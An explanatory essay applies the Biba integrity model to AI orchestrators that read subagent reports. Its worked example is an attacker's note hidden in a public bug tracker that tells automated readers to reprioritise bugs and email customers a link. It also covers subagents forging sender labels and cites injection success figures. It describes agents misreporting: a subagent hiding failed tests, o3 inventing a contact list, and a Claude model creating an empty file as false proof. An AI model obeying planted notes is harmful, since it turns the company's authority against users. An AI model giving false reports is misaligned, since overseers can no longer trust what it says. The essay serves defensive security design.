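# Biba integrity rules for orchestrators that read subagent output

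## Orchestrators, subagents and the integrity of what they report

The Biba integrity model is a set of access rules for computer systems, described in the 1970s by Kenneth Biba, a security researcher at the MITRE Corporation. It ranks programs and data by how far people can rely on them to be uncorrupted, and it keeps the less reliable from influencing the more reliable. Biba was concerned with military computers, but the same problem now arises with AI agents.

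An AI agent is a large language model that runs in a loop, planning a step, acting through software tools and reading the outcome. Some agents work in hierarchies. An *orchestrator* splits up a task, starts other agents to do the parts, and holds the permissions for consequential actions. A *subagent* does one part in its own context, usually with fewer permissions, and returns a *report*, which may be a message, a file or a set of structured fields. The orchestrator then acts on the report. Biba's rules concern whether the orchestrator may read the report and, if it does, what it may still do afterwards.

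### How a subagent starts and how its report comes back

This arrangement is most common in coding tools. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) found from talks with companies that few organisations deliberately connect agents to one another. They name commercial coding products, which start worker agents for subtasks, as the exception.

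One of those products is Claude Code, and Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* documents its mechanics for developers. The orchestrator starts a subagent by calling a tool and passing it a written prompt. Normally the subagent begins with a fresh context, the context being all the text a model has before it when it produces its next output. That context holds the subagent's own standing instructions, the orchestrator's prompt, descriptions of the available tools and, usually, the project's instruction file. It does not hold the orchestrator's conversation with the user, its earlier tool results or its standing instructions. (A "fork", which copies the whole conversation so far, is the exception.)

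The developer can also restrict the subagent's tools. A code reviewer that has only tools for reading and searching files cannot edit them, and a tool missing from its list does not exist in its session. Claude Code includes a subagent for exploring codebases, and Anthropic denies it the tools for writing and editing.

Everything a subagent reads stays in its own context, and only its final message goes back to the orchestrator. The design is largely meant to let a subagent go through dozens of files and give the orchestrator only a short summary. The message arrives as the result of the tool call, immediately if the orchestrator waited for it and in a later turn if the subagent ran in the background. It then stays in the orchestrator's context alongside the user's request and can affect every later decision. Subagents can also start their own subagents, by default down to three layers, so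 a report may be based on summaries of summaries.

Claude Code scans a subagent's message before passing it to the orchestrator. According to Anthropic, the scan looks for text that imitates the surrounding software's control tags, lines that imitate the start of a new speaker's turn, and mentions of permission settings. It neutralizes the imitations with a backslash and leaves the mentions as they are. For tags and permission settings, it also adds a warning line at the top. It never removes or rewords the subagent's text. An ordinary English sentence recommending that a release go ahead matches none of these patterns, so the orchestrator receives it unchanged.

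### A bug tracker that anyone can write to

Suppose an employee at a software company with a public bug tracker asks the orchestrator to find the most serious bug report, assign it to the right team, and hold the next software release if the bug concerns security. The orchestrator starts a subagent to read the reports.

| | What it reads | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | the staff member's request; the subagent's report | assign bug reports to teams, hold a software release, email customers |
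| Subagent | the orchestrator's prompt; public bug reports, which anyone can write | read bug reports and hand back a report |

(A "bug report" is always an entry in the public tracker. "Report" alone means what the subagent hands back.)

When all goes well, the subagent finds and reports an entry describing a login flaw that exposes other people's accounts. The orchestrator then assigns the entry to the login team and holds the release.

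Now suppose an attacker files an entry about a misaligned button. Under the description, the attacker adds a note telling any automated reader that the login flaw is a duplicate, that this entry is the urgent one, and that customers need an email with the link in the note. This is *prompt injection*, in which someone places text in data an agent reads and the model follows it as an instruction. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct injection, which arrives in the user's own turn, from indirect injection, which arrives in content the agent consumes while working, as the note in the bug tracker does.

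Narisetty and colleagues classify prompt injection as an old kind of fault, in which commands and data travel through one channel with nothing to separate them. SQL injection is a well-known example. An attacker types part of a database command into a search box, for instance, and the database runs it. Programmers prevented this by setting the command's structure before inserting the user's text. This works because a database language has a grammar that lets software tell the command from the text. English has no such boundary, and developers train models to follow instructions.

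Attempts to make models or filters recognise injected text have a poor record against attackers who adapt. Nasr and colleagues, cited by Narisetty and colleagues, tested twelve published defences, most of which had originally shown near-zero attack success. Attacks designed for each defence succeeded against most of them more than 90% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which the company has since superseded. In coding environments, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Newer models may well do better, but the number of attempts matters a great deal because a public bug tracker lets a stranger keep trying.

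The attacker's entry can affect the orchestrator's decisions in more than one way. The subagent may obey the note and report the misaligned button as the most serious bug. Or it may ignore the note but quote it in the report as something odd, so that the orchestrator reads the attacker's words directly. The attacker could also leave out the instructions and file a convincing description of a security hole that does not exist, which might be enough to get the release held. This last case is false data rather than prompt injection, so a filter that looks for instructions would miss it. Any rule that protects the orchestrator has to deal with both false data and injected instructions.

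### Why restricting the subagent does not protect the orchestrator

The company has followed the usual advice and given the subagent only the permissions its job needs. This limits the damage the subagent can do by itself, since it cannot email customers even if the note fools it. But the orchestrator can email them, and it relies on the subagent's text when deciding what to do. Similarly, a read-only code reviewer cannot merge code, but if it reports that a malicious change is safe, an agent with merge rights may merge it.

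Security engineers call this the *confused deputy* problem. A confused deputy is a program induced to use its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* gave the problem its name and illustrates it with a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler let users name a file to receive debugging output. The company also wanted it to record usage statistics, so it had permission to write files in the compiler's own directory, which also held the billing records. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler then used its own permission to overwrite the bills, which the user had no right to do.

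The compiler's code was correct when it was written. According to Hardy, it became wrong on the day the company added the extra permission. The compiler then had authority from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and it had no way to indicate which authority it was using for which file. The same can happen to an orchestrator. One that only summarises bug reports for a person to read is fairly harmless, but the same agent with the same prompt becomes a deputy once somebody lets it hold releases.

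Reid and colleagues apply the definition to agents. An agent without permission for an action asks an agent that has it, and the second agent takes the request as legitimate. They consider language models especially prone to this because developers generally do not train them to question the authority behind a prompt. One of their remedies is to narrow permissions at each step of delegation. This is sensible but does little for the bug tracker, where the subagent already has the minimum permissions and the problem is its influence on the orchestrator. They also recommend checking, at every privileged action, that the agent's principal (the person or organisation it acts for) has sanctioned the request. This check would catch the email to customers, which nobody asked for. It is less clear that it would catch the wrong assignment or a needless hold, since the staff member did ask the orchestrator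 to assign a bug report and to hold the release if necessary.

Hardy's remedy has a similar problem. He favoured *capabilities*, tokens that both identify a file and authorise a program to write to it. The user would have to supply a token for the output file and could not supply one for the billing file. This works when the question is whose authority the program is using. But when the orchestrator holds back the release because of a security hole that a stranger invented, it is using the right authority and acting on false information.

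In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey of 84 papers, benchmarks and systems, Zhang (2026) argues that agents treat one another's output as trusted language, so a compromised tool result becomes an instruction to the orchestrator once it has passed through a subagent's summary. Zhang adds that a poisoned summary can make an orchestrator send a task to the wrong place, and credits TAMAS, a safety benchmark for groups of agents, with observing this. Zhang draws on other people's work and does not measure how often injected text survives summarising. Summarising presumably removes some of it, but it would be unwise to rely on that when an attacker can write the text with the summary in mind.

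Agents can also mislead one another without an attacker. Reid and colleagues recount an episode from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When asked to look it up, a Claude model created an empty file with a plausible name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching for the list while people repeatedly told them it did not exist. One anecdote from 2025 is little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows how an unsupported claim can gain credibility as it passes between agents.

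### Integrity, and the report Biba wrote for the Air Force

*Confidentiality* means that information does not reach people who should not see it. *Integrity* means that nobody changes information, or a program's behaviour, without the right to do so. If the attacker's note got the orchestrator to email customer records to a stranger, that would breach confidentiality. If the note stopped a sound release from going out, that would breach only integrity, because no secret would leak.

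When Biba wrote MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), military computer security was almost entirely about secrecy. The Air Force wanted a shared computer it could certify for classified work, and by "security" it meant control over who could observe classified information. Biba argued that sabotage could matter more than disclosure. His example is a database of interstate transport routes. Nearly everyone should be able to read it, because many unimportant programs use it, but almost no one should be able to change it, because military logistics would depend on its being correct in a national emergency. A single secrecy level cannot express both requirements.

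Biba therefore gave programs and data a second rank, the *integrity level*. A higher level means more trust. He based the level of data on the damage that sabotaging it would cause, and the level of a program mainly on the trustworthiness of the person running it. If only equally trusted programs can alter the data, a reader can also use its level to judge how far to rely on it. The system records the integrity level of an agent or a piece of data in a *label* attached to it.

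Biba's strict policy for using these levels reverses an earlier model of military secrecy by David Bell and Leonard LaPadula. Their model let information move only upwards, from less secret to more secret, even if some of the programs handling it were malicious. Under Biba's policy, which he called the "dual" of the secrecy policy, information moves only downwards, from more trusted to less trusted, so a trusted program may not read less trusted data.

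Biba's rules ban reading lower-integrity data as well as tampering with higher-integrity data, because sabotage can be indirect as well as direct. In his comparison, published by MITRE, an attacker may come at you with a knife or poison your food. Keeping dangerous people at a distance protects you from the knife, but to avoid the poison you must also make sure that nobody hires them as cooks. In computing, the knife is a malicious program that overwrites another program's data, and the poison is a malicious routine that the victim chooses to use. Removing the subagent's write permissions prevents only the direct kind of sabotage. The subagent still prepares everything the orchestrator reads, using material that strangers supply.

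In the bug-tracker example, the staff member's request has high integrity and the public bug reports have low integrity. The orchestrator needs a high level because it can hold releases and email customers. The label on the subagent's report is disputed, though Narisetty and colleagues follow common practice and treat other agents' output as untrusted.

Biba assumed that somebody had already verified that a program behaved properly, and he designed his policies to stop outsiders from corrupting it after that. He left faults inside the program to program verification. Nobody has verified a language model in that sense, so an orchestrator that reads only trusted text can still misjudge which bug is the most serious, and no integrity level will prevent it.

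## The no-read-down rule and what it forbids an orchestrator

Biba's paper for MITRE sets out three integrity policies. According to Millen's encyclopedia entry *Biba Model* (2011), the strict integrity policy became well known as "the" Biba policy. Biba recommended it over the other two because he thought it gave the most protection practicable and that a simple rule with no exceptions would be easier to understand and certify.

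### Biba's three strict rules

*Subjects* are the parts of a computer system that process information, and *objects* are the parts that store it. A function, il, gives each subject and object an integrity level, and il(a) ≤ il(b) means that b is at least as trusted as a. A level consists of a class, such as Secret, and a set of compartments, such as logistics or budget control, so some levels can't be ranked against each other. For example, a logistics program and a budget file of the same class have no ranking, so the strict rules don't allow the program any access to the file.

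Biba described three things a subject can do:

- It *observes* information when it tests the information and can end up in a different state depending on what it finds.
- It *modifies* an object when it changes the object in a way that a later observer could detect.
- It *invokes* another subject when it requests a service from it.

The strict policy has one rule for each.

| Rule | In symbols | In words |
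|---|---|---|
| No read down | s observes o ⇒ il(s) ≤ il(o) | A subject may observe only objects at or above its own level |
| No write up | s modifies o ⇒ il(o) ≤ il(s) | A subject may modify only objects at or below its own level |
| No invocation up | s₁ invokes s₂ ⇒ il(s₂) ≤ il(s₁) | A subject may invoke only subjects at or below its own level |

Biba then proved that information cannot move to a higher integrity level through a chain of intermediaries. Suppose subject s₁ observes object o₁ and modifies object o₂. The no-read-down rule requires il(s₁) ≤ il(o₁), and the no-write-up rule requires il(o₂) ≤ il(s₁), so il(o₂) ≤ il(o₁). If another subject observes o₂ and modifies o₃, the same reasoning gives il(o₃) ≤ il(o₂), and so on to the end of the chain. Extra layers of review by agents therefore do not raise a text's integrity level. If one subagent summarises a stranger's bug report,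 a second checks the summary and a third rewrites it, the final text's level is still no higher than the bug report's.

### Applying the rules to agents

| Biba's term | In an agent system | In the bug-tracker example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | an agent, or an ordinary program | the orchestrator, the subagent, the program that sends email |
| Object | a file, a database entry, a stored memory, a communication channel | bug reports, release settings, the customer email channel |
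| Observe | take text into the context | the subagent opens a bug report |
| Modify | call a tool that changes something | the orchestrator holds a release |
| Invoke | start, wake or message an agent | the orchestrator starts the subagent |

Most of this follows Biba closely. He offered invocation as a prototype for communication between processes and counted creating, deleting and waking a process as invocations. He also treated a channel to an outside device as an object, so sending something over it counts as modifying it. The company can therefore give the customer email channel a high integrity level, and the no-write-up rule will stop a low-level subagent from using it. A *protected action* is one that policy reserves for high-integrity control in this way.

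Biba counted executing a program as observing the file that holds its instructions. So an orchestrator that runs a script written by a low-integrity subagent has read down, even if it never looks at the script's text.

"Observe" is the hardest term to apply. A model should be treated as having observed everything in its context, even text it does not seem to act on, because it computes each new piece of output from the whole context. A sentence that made no difference to one step may change a tool call much later, and nobody can reliably tell from the output whether it did. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements by Zverev and colleagues, who found that current models do not keep instructions and data usefully apart, and that neither prompting nor further training reliably makes them do so. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) concludes that, at present, one can only assume that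 a model's output carries the labels of all its inputs.

This is a worst-case assumption. Much of what a model reads surely makes no difference to a given decision, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that such caution can leave every piece of data carrying every label, which makes the labels useless. But software has to apply a reading rule before text enters the context, when nobody can know what effect it will have. It therefore makes sense to treat an agent as having read a text once it enters the agent's context.

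The software that applies the rule must also run outside the model. Biba relied on a *reference monitor*, a component that checks every access, that unauthorised people cannot alter, and that provably follows the policy. An instruction in the orchestrator's prompt to disregard untrusted text would not meet these requirements.

GitHub has built something close to this for agents that work on repositories it hosts. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* gives rules for reading and writing that match Biba's first two. Merged code has the highest level, followed by content from the project's owners, members and collaborators, then from outside contributors, then from everyone else. The repository's maintainers set a minimum level for each agent. According to GitHub, a gateway checks every item that a tool call returns and removes those below the minimum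 before the model sees them.

### Reports that arrive and reports the orchestrator fetches

A subagent can send its report to the orchestrator, or the orchestrator can fetch it. The strict policy forbids both, but under different rules.

Claude Code has an experimental feature in which a lead agent works with "teammates" that run as separate sessions. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* explains that messages reach the lead automatically, and that a teammate sends the lead its final answer in a notification when it finishes. In Biba's terms, the teammate invokes the lead. The policy allows this only if the lead's integrity level is no higher than the teammate's, so it forbids a Low teammate from messaging a High lead.

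Anthropic's Claude Code takes a milder approach. It labels a teammate's message for the receiving agent as coming from another Claude session, not from the user. In one mode, a classifier also reviews each message and can block it before delivery. But any message that gets through still enters the lead's context.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) recommends that subagents store some kinds of work in an external system and give the lead agent only a short reference, which the lead can use to fetch the work. If a High lead opens a file that a Low subagent wrote, it reads down. The no-write-up rule prevents the subagent from modifying a High object, so the file must be Low, and the no-read-down rule forbids the lead from reading it.

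If the subagent writes the reference, an orchestrator that reads it is still reading subagent output. Even a file name can pass on an attacker's claim. If a subagent calls its file "login-flaw-is-a-duplicate", the orchestrator reads that claim when it lists the folder. Anyone who can change a name can also direct a program to the wrong file, which is why Biba required a directory to rank at least as high as the files in it.

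The ordinary subagent call, in which only the final message comes back, also breaks the rules when the orchestrator and subagent have different integrity levels. Biba analysed such a call as two invocations. The caller invokes the other subject and waits, and the other subject returns by invoking the caller. Each must have the right to invoke the other, so il(subagent) ≤ il(orchestrator) and il(orchestrator) ≤ il(subagent), which means the two levels must be equal. A higher-level orchestrator can therefore give work to a Low subagent but cannot get anything back, not even a signal that the work is finished, because that signal is also an invocation.

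The system's builder needs different software to block sending than to block fetching. A company might make subagents' files unreadable to the orchestrator but forget about messages. Biba's rule for mailboxes covers those that receive messages from both trusted and untrusted senders. Each message has its own integrity level, and a process may take out only messages at or above its own level.

Delegating downward remains legal. The orchestrator may start a Low subagent, and the subagent may read the orchestrator's prompt, which ranks above it. (The prompt might contain secrets that the subagent should not have, but that is a matter of confidentiality, which the integrity rules ignore.)

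### The bug tracker under the strict rules

Suppose the company assigns the level High to the orchestrator, the staff member's request, the release settings and the customer email channel, and Low to the public bug reports and the subagent. The orchestrator reads the request and starts the subagent, which reads the tracker, finds the login flaw and writes a report. The report is Low, so the orchestrator is not allowed to receive it.

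The note hidden in the entry about the misaligned button can no longer get the orchestrator to email customers, and a stranger can no longer delay the release by inventing a security hole. Unfortunately, the honest entry about the login flaw cannot delay the release either, because the rule depends on where a text came from and not on whether it is true.

The orchestrator can still:

- read High data, such as the staff member's request and the company's release calendar;
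- start more subagents, including one that checks the first one's work, though none of the Low ones can report back;
- hold the release or email customers, if the staff member's request and other High data are enough to settle the matter;
- write to Low places, for instance by posting a comment in the tracker.

It cannot find out which bug is the most serious, so it cannot do what the staff member asked.

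The company can still automate some of the task by changing the integrity levels. Assigning a bug report to the wrong team might waste only an hour, so the company could rank assignments Low and let the subagent make them itself. An attacker could then send a bug report to the wrong team, but could not hold a release or reach customers. A person would decide whether to hold the release.

Users of GitHub's filter face a similar choice. If the maintainers of a public repository set no minimum, GitHub applies one that admits only content from owners, members, collaborators and a few trusted accounts, plus anything the maintainers have approved. GitHub Next suggests a lower minimum for agents that sort bug reports, because they need input from the community. That setting admits outside contributors but still excludes people with no connection to the project, presumably including many customers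 who discover a login flaw. The agent would have no sign that anything was missing, because the gateway gives it only the shortened list and records the removals in a log for people to inspect later.

*L3M* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, lets a small amount of information through instead. A program gives the bug report to a subagent that has no permissions and asks, "Does this report a regression in the parser?" The program turns the reply into one of three fixed words, and only that word reaches the agent in charge. Each call therefore lets the bug report influence that agent by at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits, provided the timing of the call and any failures carry no further information.

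This helps by keeping the attacker's sentences out of the orchestrator's context. It still breaks the strict rule, because an agent that chooses what to do based on a Low word is observing Low data in Biba's sense. One word is also enough to delay a release. The limit restricts how much an attacker can communicate in each call, but the damage depends on what the company lets the word decide.

### Not reading and not acting

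The argument against letting an orchestrator act on low-integrity reports goes like this:

1. The orchestrator can take protected actions.
2. Outsiders can influence what a low-integrity report contains.
3. Once the report is in the orchestrator's context, it can affect any later action, and nobody can verify that it has not.
4. So if the orchestrator reads the report and then takes a protected action, an outsider may have influenced that action.
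5. Outsiders should have no influence over protected actions.
6. Therefore, the orchestrator must not read a low-integrity report and then take a protected action.

The conclusion forbids an orchestrator from both reading untrusted subagent output and acting afterward. The orchestrator can comply by not reading the output, as Biba's strict policy requires. It can also read the output and then refrain from acting, which is the idea behind policies that lower an agent's integrity level when it reads something untrusted.

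These two demands are easy to confuse. Narisetty and colleagues, for example, give Biba's first rule as a ban on reading lower data "without being lowered to that level", but the strict rule has no such exception. The exception lets an orchestrator read the bug reports if it loses the right to email customers, whereas under the strict rule it keeps that right but never learns what the reports contain.

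Agent systems have used both approaches. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) compares CaMeL and FIDES, two systems that track where data came from. In CaMeL, the agent's plan cannot depend on what its tools return. In FIDES, the agent may read a tool's result in full, but doing so marks its context as untrusted and restricts what it can do later. Like FIDES, the system in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) gives the agent a choice. The outer agent receives a subagent's result sealed, and opening it changes the outer agent's own label.

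So the argument establishes the no-read-down rule only if we add a premise, such as that the orchestrator must keep its full authority throughout the task. That may be true of an orchestrator that has to be ready to hold a release at any moment. Biba preferred fixed levels for the more practical reason that programs are awkward to write if their level can change while they run.

Preventing the orchestrator from reading low-integrity data also does not guarantee that its actions are safe. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe a user who asks an agent to retrieve an invoice and, the next day, to pay it. An attacker has put their own account number on the invoice. Even if the planning agent never sees the invoice and plans exactly what the user wanted, the payment tool would still send the money to the attacker. Girrens and Wang's system therefore hides tool results from the planner and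 separately checks the integrity of each tool call's inputs. They say that the earlier system f-secure protected the planner without checking the inputs to every call.

Biba's policy covers the invoice if the company applies it to every subject, including the program that makes payments. If that program's level is High, it may not read a Low account number. Designers leave a gap when they apply the no-read-down rule to the orchestrator but forget to apply it to the orchestrator's tools.

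The weakest step in the argument is the claim that outsiders should have no influence over protected actions. The company made its bug tracker public so that strangers' discoveries could affect its releases. Girrens and Wang also acknowledge that many legitimate tasks require actions to depend on low-integrity data from outside. A more reasonable claim is that outsiders should have no influence beyond what somebody with authority has approved, but the strict rules contain no step for deciding what to approve.

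### Does the rule defeat the purpose of delegation?

People usually delegate because they want an answer back. In Anthropic's research system, the lead agent reads what the subagents find, decides whether it needs more research, and combines the results. In 2025, a Claude Opus 4 lead with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Claude Opus 4 working alone by 90.2%. That result comes from the company's internal test of models that are now old, but a lead that could not read its subagents' findings would presumably lose most of the benefit. Biba accepted that some users would find his strict rules "too cumbersome for practical use".

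The rule is less damaging than this suggests, because it only compares levels, and many orchestrators do not need a high one. Biba gave a program the lowest level that would let it do its job. A research agent that searches the web and writes an answer for a person to read takes no protected actions, so its owner can rank it Low and let it read every report. The improvement Anthropic measured came from research tasks, so a company could probably get most of it without breaking Biba's rules, as long as it did not also let the lead agent make payments or merge code.

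Strict Biba also suits subagents whose work the orchestrator never needs to see. Anthropic recommends that some output, such as code, written reports and charts, bypass the orchestrator, because passing it through loses information and makes the model process more text. Although the recommendation was not made for security, the arrangement complies with Biba's rules if the output goes straight to a user or into a low-integrity store and the orchestrator does not open it. GitHub similarly says that an agent that detects spam may read everything, provided that nobody applies its output without review.

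At the software company, the subagent could send its report on the login flaw to the staff member, who could read it and tell the orchestrator to hold the release. That instruction is High because it comes from the staff member, but the label is justified only if the staff member makes the decision. If they paste the subagent's text into their own message, the orchestrator receives the attacker's words with a High label. Narisetty and colleagues credit this worry to Willison, who gave prompt injection its name.

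An orchestrator cannot do its job under the strict policy if it has to act on information from outsiders with no person in between, as when it pays invoices or holds releases overnight. Its owners have to relax the policy or bring a person back in.

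## Which subagent reports count as low-integrity

The subagent's report in the bug-tracker example is clearly Low, because strangers write the text it summarises. Other reports are harder to classify, because "low-trust" may mean that a subagent has few permissions, that it has read text from outsiders, or that its model is careless or dishonest. Subagents often have one of these properties without the others, so an orchestrator's owner has to decide which should determine the label.

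### Four reports from four subagents

Suppose the software company's orchestrator receives these reports:

- The calendar report comes from a subagent whose only tool reads the company's release calendar. It gives Thursday as the date of the next release.
- The web report comes from a subagent that can merge code. The subagent looked up an error message on a public web page and now recommends turning off a security check.
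- The mistaken report comes from a subagent that read only the company's own test results. No attacker played any part, but the subagent miscounted the failures.
- The dishonest report comes from another subagent that read only the test results. It states that every test passed, although the subagent's working notes list three failures. Nobody instructed it to hide them.

| | Label by permissions | Label by provenance | Label by reliability |
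|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar report | Low | High | High, if the owner trusts the model |
| Web report | High | Low | High, if the owner trusts the model |
| Mistaken report | depends on the subagent's tools | High | Low, if anybody knew of the mistake |
| Dishonest report | depends on the subagent's tools | High | Low, if anybody knew of the lie |

*Provenance* means the origin of a text, including the origin of everything its author read before writing it.

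### Why permissions are a poor guide

Labelling reports by the subagent's permissions gives the calendar report low integrity and the web report high integrity, when it should be the reverse. The orchestrator could not learn the release date from a subagent that no outsider can reach, but it could act on a stranger's web page because the subagent that read the page also had merge rights. A subagent's permissions limit what it can do next, but they don't show what influenced the text it has already written.

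A program does not deserve a High level just because somebody has let it change High data. The mistake is understandable, because Biba's no-write-up rule requires a program to have a High level before it can change High data. But an administrator who grants merge rights to an agent that browses the web has taken a risk, and the grant is not evidence that the agent is trustworthy.

Biba also gave each program the lowest level that its job requires. For the calendar subagent, that level is High, because its job includes writing a report for a High orchestrator. The orchestrator may read only High data, which only a High subagent may write.

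In practice, permissions may not distinguish a subagent from its orchestrator. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether subagents in three command-line coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI) could write files outside the project's workspace. They tested each product under three permission modes, and in all 45 runs the subagent could write outside the workspace exactly when its parent could. If a company based integrity labels on permissions, a subagent sent to browse the web would get the same level as the orchestrator, unless a developer had restricted the subagent's tools.

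A subagent's read permissions are a better guide to the integrity of its report than its permissions to act. If its tools can reach only the release calendar, its owner knows before it starts that no web page will influence the report. Labeling reports by read permissions is easy and safe but crude, since a subagent that could have browsed the web but never did would also be labeled Low.

### What the subagent has read

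If we label reports by provenance, the calendar report is High and the web report is Low. This fits the argument for the no-read-down rule, which is about outsiders' influence on protected actions. If we must assume that anything in a model's context may affect its output, a report's level is the lowest level of anything in the subagent's context when it wrote the report.

Besides the files the subagent opened, that context holds standing instructions, tool descriptions and any *skills*, which are packages of instructions and scripts that users install. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu et al., 2026) cites an audit of 42,447 skills that found at least one security vulnerability in 26.1% of them. Most of these vulnerabilities may be accidental, but a subagent that uses a stranger's skill should not get a High label just because it opened only company files.

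A subagent's starting level matters too. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, describe a system that labels agents' contexts and checks the labels before each tool call. When an agent in APPA starts a branch with a copy of its conversation, the branch begins at the parent's current level. Otherwise, an orchestrator that had already read a stranger's text could start a fresh subagent, have it restate the text, and get it back with a High label. (Kravchenko and colleagues make this point about secrets, but it applies equally to integrity.)

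The web report should be Low even if the web page contained no instructions. Qu and colleagues describe an agent that reviews scientific papers. One paper includes the boast that leading experts regard it as the best work in the field, and the agent gives it too high a score, although nothing in the paper tells the agent to do so. They express the property that this agent lacks as

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

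where J is the agent's decision, q is the user's request, d is the untrusted data, and δ is an addition to the data that has no bearing on the right answer. An agent with this property would give the paper the same score with or without the boast. In their assessment, CaMeL fully controls which actions untrusted data can trigger and where data can flow, but does not protect an agent's judgement in this sense.

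### Mistakes and dishonesty

Labeling by provenance also gives the mistaken report and the dishonest report a High label, because both subagents read only the company's test results. An orchestrator that followed Biba's rules could read either report and then release broken software.

Biba did not design his rules to prevent this. In his paper for MITRE, he distinguished *external* threats from *internal* ones. In an external threat, another program supplies false data, misuses a function or alters the program directly. In an internal threat, the program itself is malicious or, as he thought more likely, incorrect. He concluded that checking each access while a program runs cannot, in general, deal with internal threats, so he left them to program verification.

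His comparison with knives and poison also covers self-harm. Only some certification of your "ability and desire" to look after yourself can prevent that. The subagent that miscounted lacked the ability to report accurately, and the one that hid the failures lacked the desire. Nobody can yet certify either for a language model, because verification compares a program with a specification, and nobody has a specification of "summarise these test results accurately" that is precise enough for a proof.

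One response is to label every model's output Low until somebody verifies the model. This is faithful to Biba but too restrictive. The orchestrator is also a language model, often the same one as its subagents, so it would be Low too and could not take any protected action. A person or an ordinary program would have to handle every release and payment.

There is a more useful response, because Biba defined threats from the viewpoint of the program under attack. A dishonest subagent has an internal fault, but from the orchestrator's viewpoint it is another program supplying false data, which is an external threat. Biba's rules can therefore protect the orchestrator if somebody has a reason to give the subagent a Low level beforehand. The subagent might run on an unfamiliar supplier's model, for example, or testers might have caught its model lying. The owner could set a ceiling for each model:

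il(report) = min(ceiling for the model, lowest level of anything in its context)

Biba did something similar with people, whose trustworthiness limited the levels that their programs could have.

A ceiling applies to all of a model's reports, because nobody knows at the time which one is wrong. If the subagents run on the same model as the orchestrator, they will presumably have the same ceiling, and the mistaken and dishonest reports will get through. The company needs some other protection, such as an ordinary program that counts the failed tests. Restricting the report's format is not enough because, as Kravchenko and colleagues point out, a malicious subagent limited to a few allowed values can still choose a false one.

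The ceiling could also change with experience. *SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lowers an agent's level when it misuses information and can raise it after a good record. The system keeps a trust score for each agent using a Beta distribution, which represents uncertainty about the probability that the agent follows the policy. Operations on sensitive information count more, and promotion requires a score above a threshold such as 0.98. If every operation counted equally, the score were the distribution's mean and the agent started from a uniform prior, it would need 49 clean operations in a row.

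A subagent that sorts bug reports could reach that number in a day. Its record would be weak evidence of ability, because an unnoticed mistake looks like a clean operation. A dishonest agent could also behave well until the stakes were high, although the extra weight on sensitive operations makes this harder. A clean record on 49 bug reports gives no assurance about the fiftieth, which a stranger has just written. A good record might justify a higher ceiling for the model but should not override provenance.

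### Who attaches the labels

A model should not label its own reports, since an attacker who could influence the report could also influence the label. The software that runs the agents has to attach the labels, following rules that people write about each source. These rules belong to the *trusted base*, the components whose failure would break the guarantee. In APPA, for example, the trusted base includes the program that checks tool calls, developers' descriptions of each tool, and the code that converts or cleans data, but not the model or replies from unvetted tools. If an administrator described the public bug tracker as an internal database, the software could enforce the no-read-down rule perfectly and still pass a stranger's note to the orchestrator.

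Narisetty and colleagues found this part under-specified in every system they surveyed. They expect deployments to fail where the software has to match a label to the right header, stretch of text or upstream agent. In the bug tracker, an employee might file an entry that quotes a customer's email. If the software labels entries by author, it labels the customer's words High. To label the quotation separately, it has to detect where the quotation starts and ends.

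Text that a staff member pastes into a request raises the same difficulty. A separate field for pasted material, labeled Low, would help people who use it, unless an attacker persuaded someone to paste text into the request itself.

Some data has no label. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES treats such data as trusted, so a developer who forgets to label one tool may let outsiders' data pass as trusted. Treating unlabelled data as Low is safer, but then reports that use any unlabelled internal tool can't be used for protected actions, and busy developers may be tempted to mark everything High.

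APPA puts off the decision instead. Kravchenko and colleagues label the output of an undescribed tool *Unknown*, which is outside the order of trust rather than between High and Low. For each context, the system records the level established so far and a list of the sources that nobody has assessed. Suppose the orchestrator reads the release calendar, which is High, and then a staff rota from a tool with no description. The record becomes (High, {rota}), and the orchestrator can keep working. If it tries to hold a release, the system must check whether everything in the context is High. To do this, it runs a *cast*, a procedure the company has registered to give such data a definite level, up to a fixed maximum. The system allows the hold if the cast makes the rota High, and blocks it if the cast makes the rota Low or no cast exists.

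Kravchenko and colleagues prove that a cast can never raise the level already established. They also prove that any action APPA allows would have passed if every tool had been labelled in advance, provided that no cast gives data more trust than it deserves. The company can therefore start using APPA before it has described all its tools, but its casts still have to be correct.

Labels can also disappear when software stores data. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li and colleagues found that in all three coding agents, text an agent wrote to a memory file reappeared in the model's input at the next session. If a subagent had copied that text from a web page, nothing in the later session would indicate that. When they added a forged record to saved sessions and resumed them, each product loaded the record as a message from the user in eight runs out of eight. They do not consider this an exploit, because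 it requires write access to the user's files. But if the software takes labels from saved sessions, the session files are part of the trusted base, and an agent must not be able to edit them.

### Forging the sender label

Coding agents label each report with the name of the agent that wrote it. In the same study, Li and colleagues had a subagent include in its report a false label naming a different sender. Claude Code indented the report and rewrote the false label. Gemini CLI enclosed the report in JSON, a structured data format, which kept the false label separate from the real one. Codex CLI placed the report unchanged under a plain-text label, so nothing distinguished the false label from a real one.

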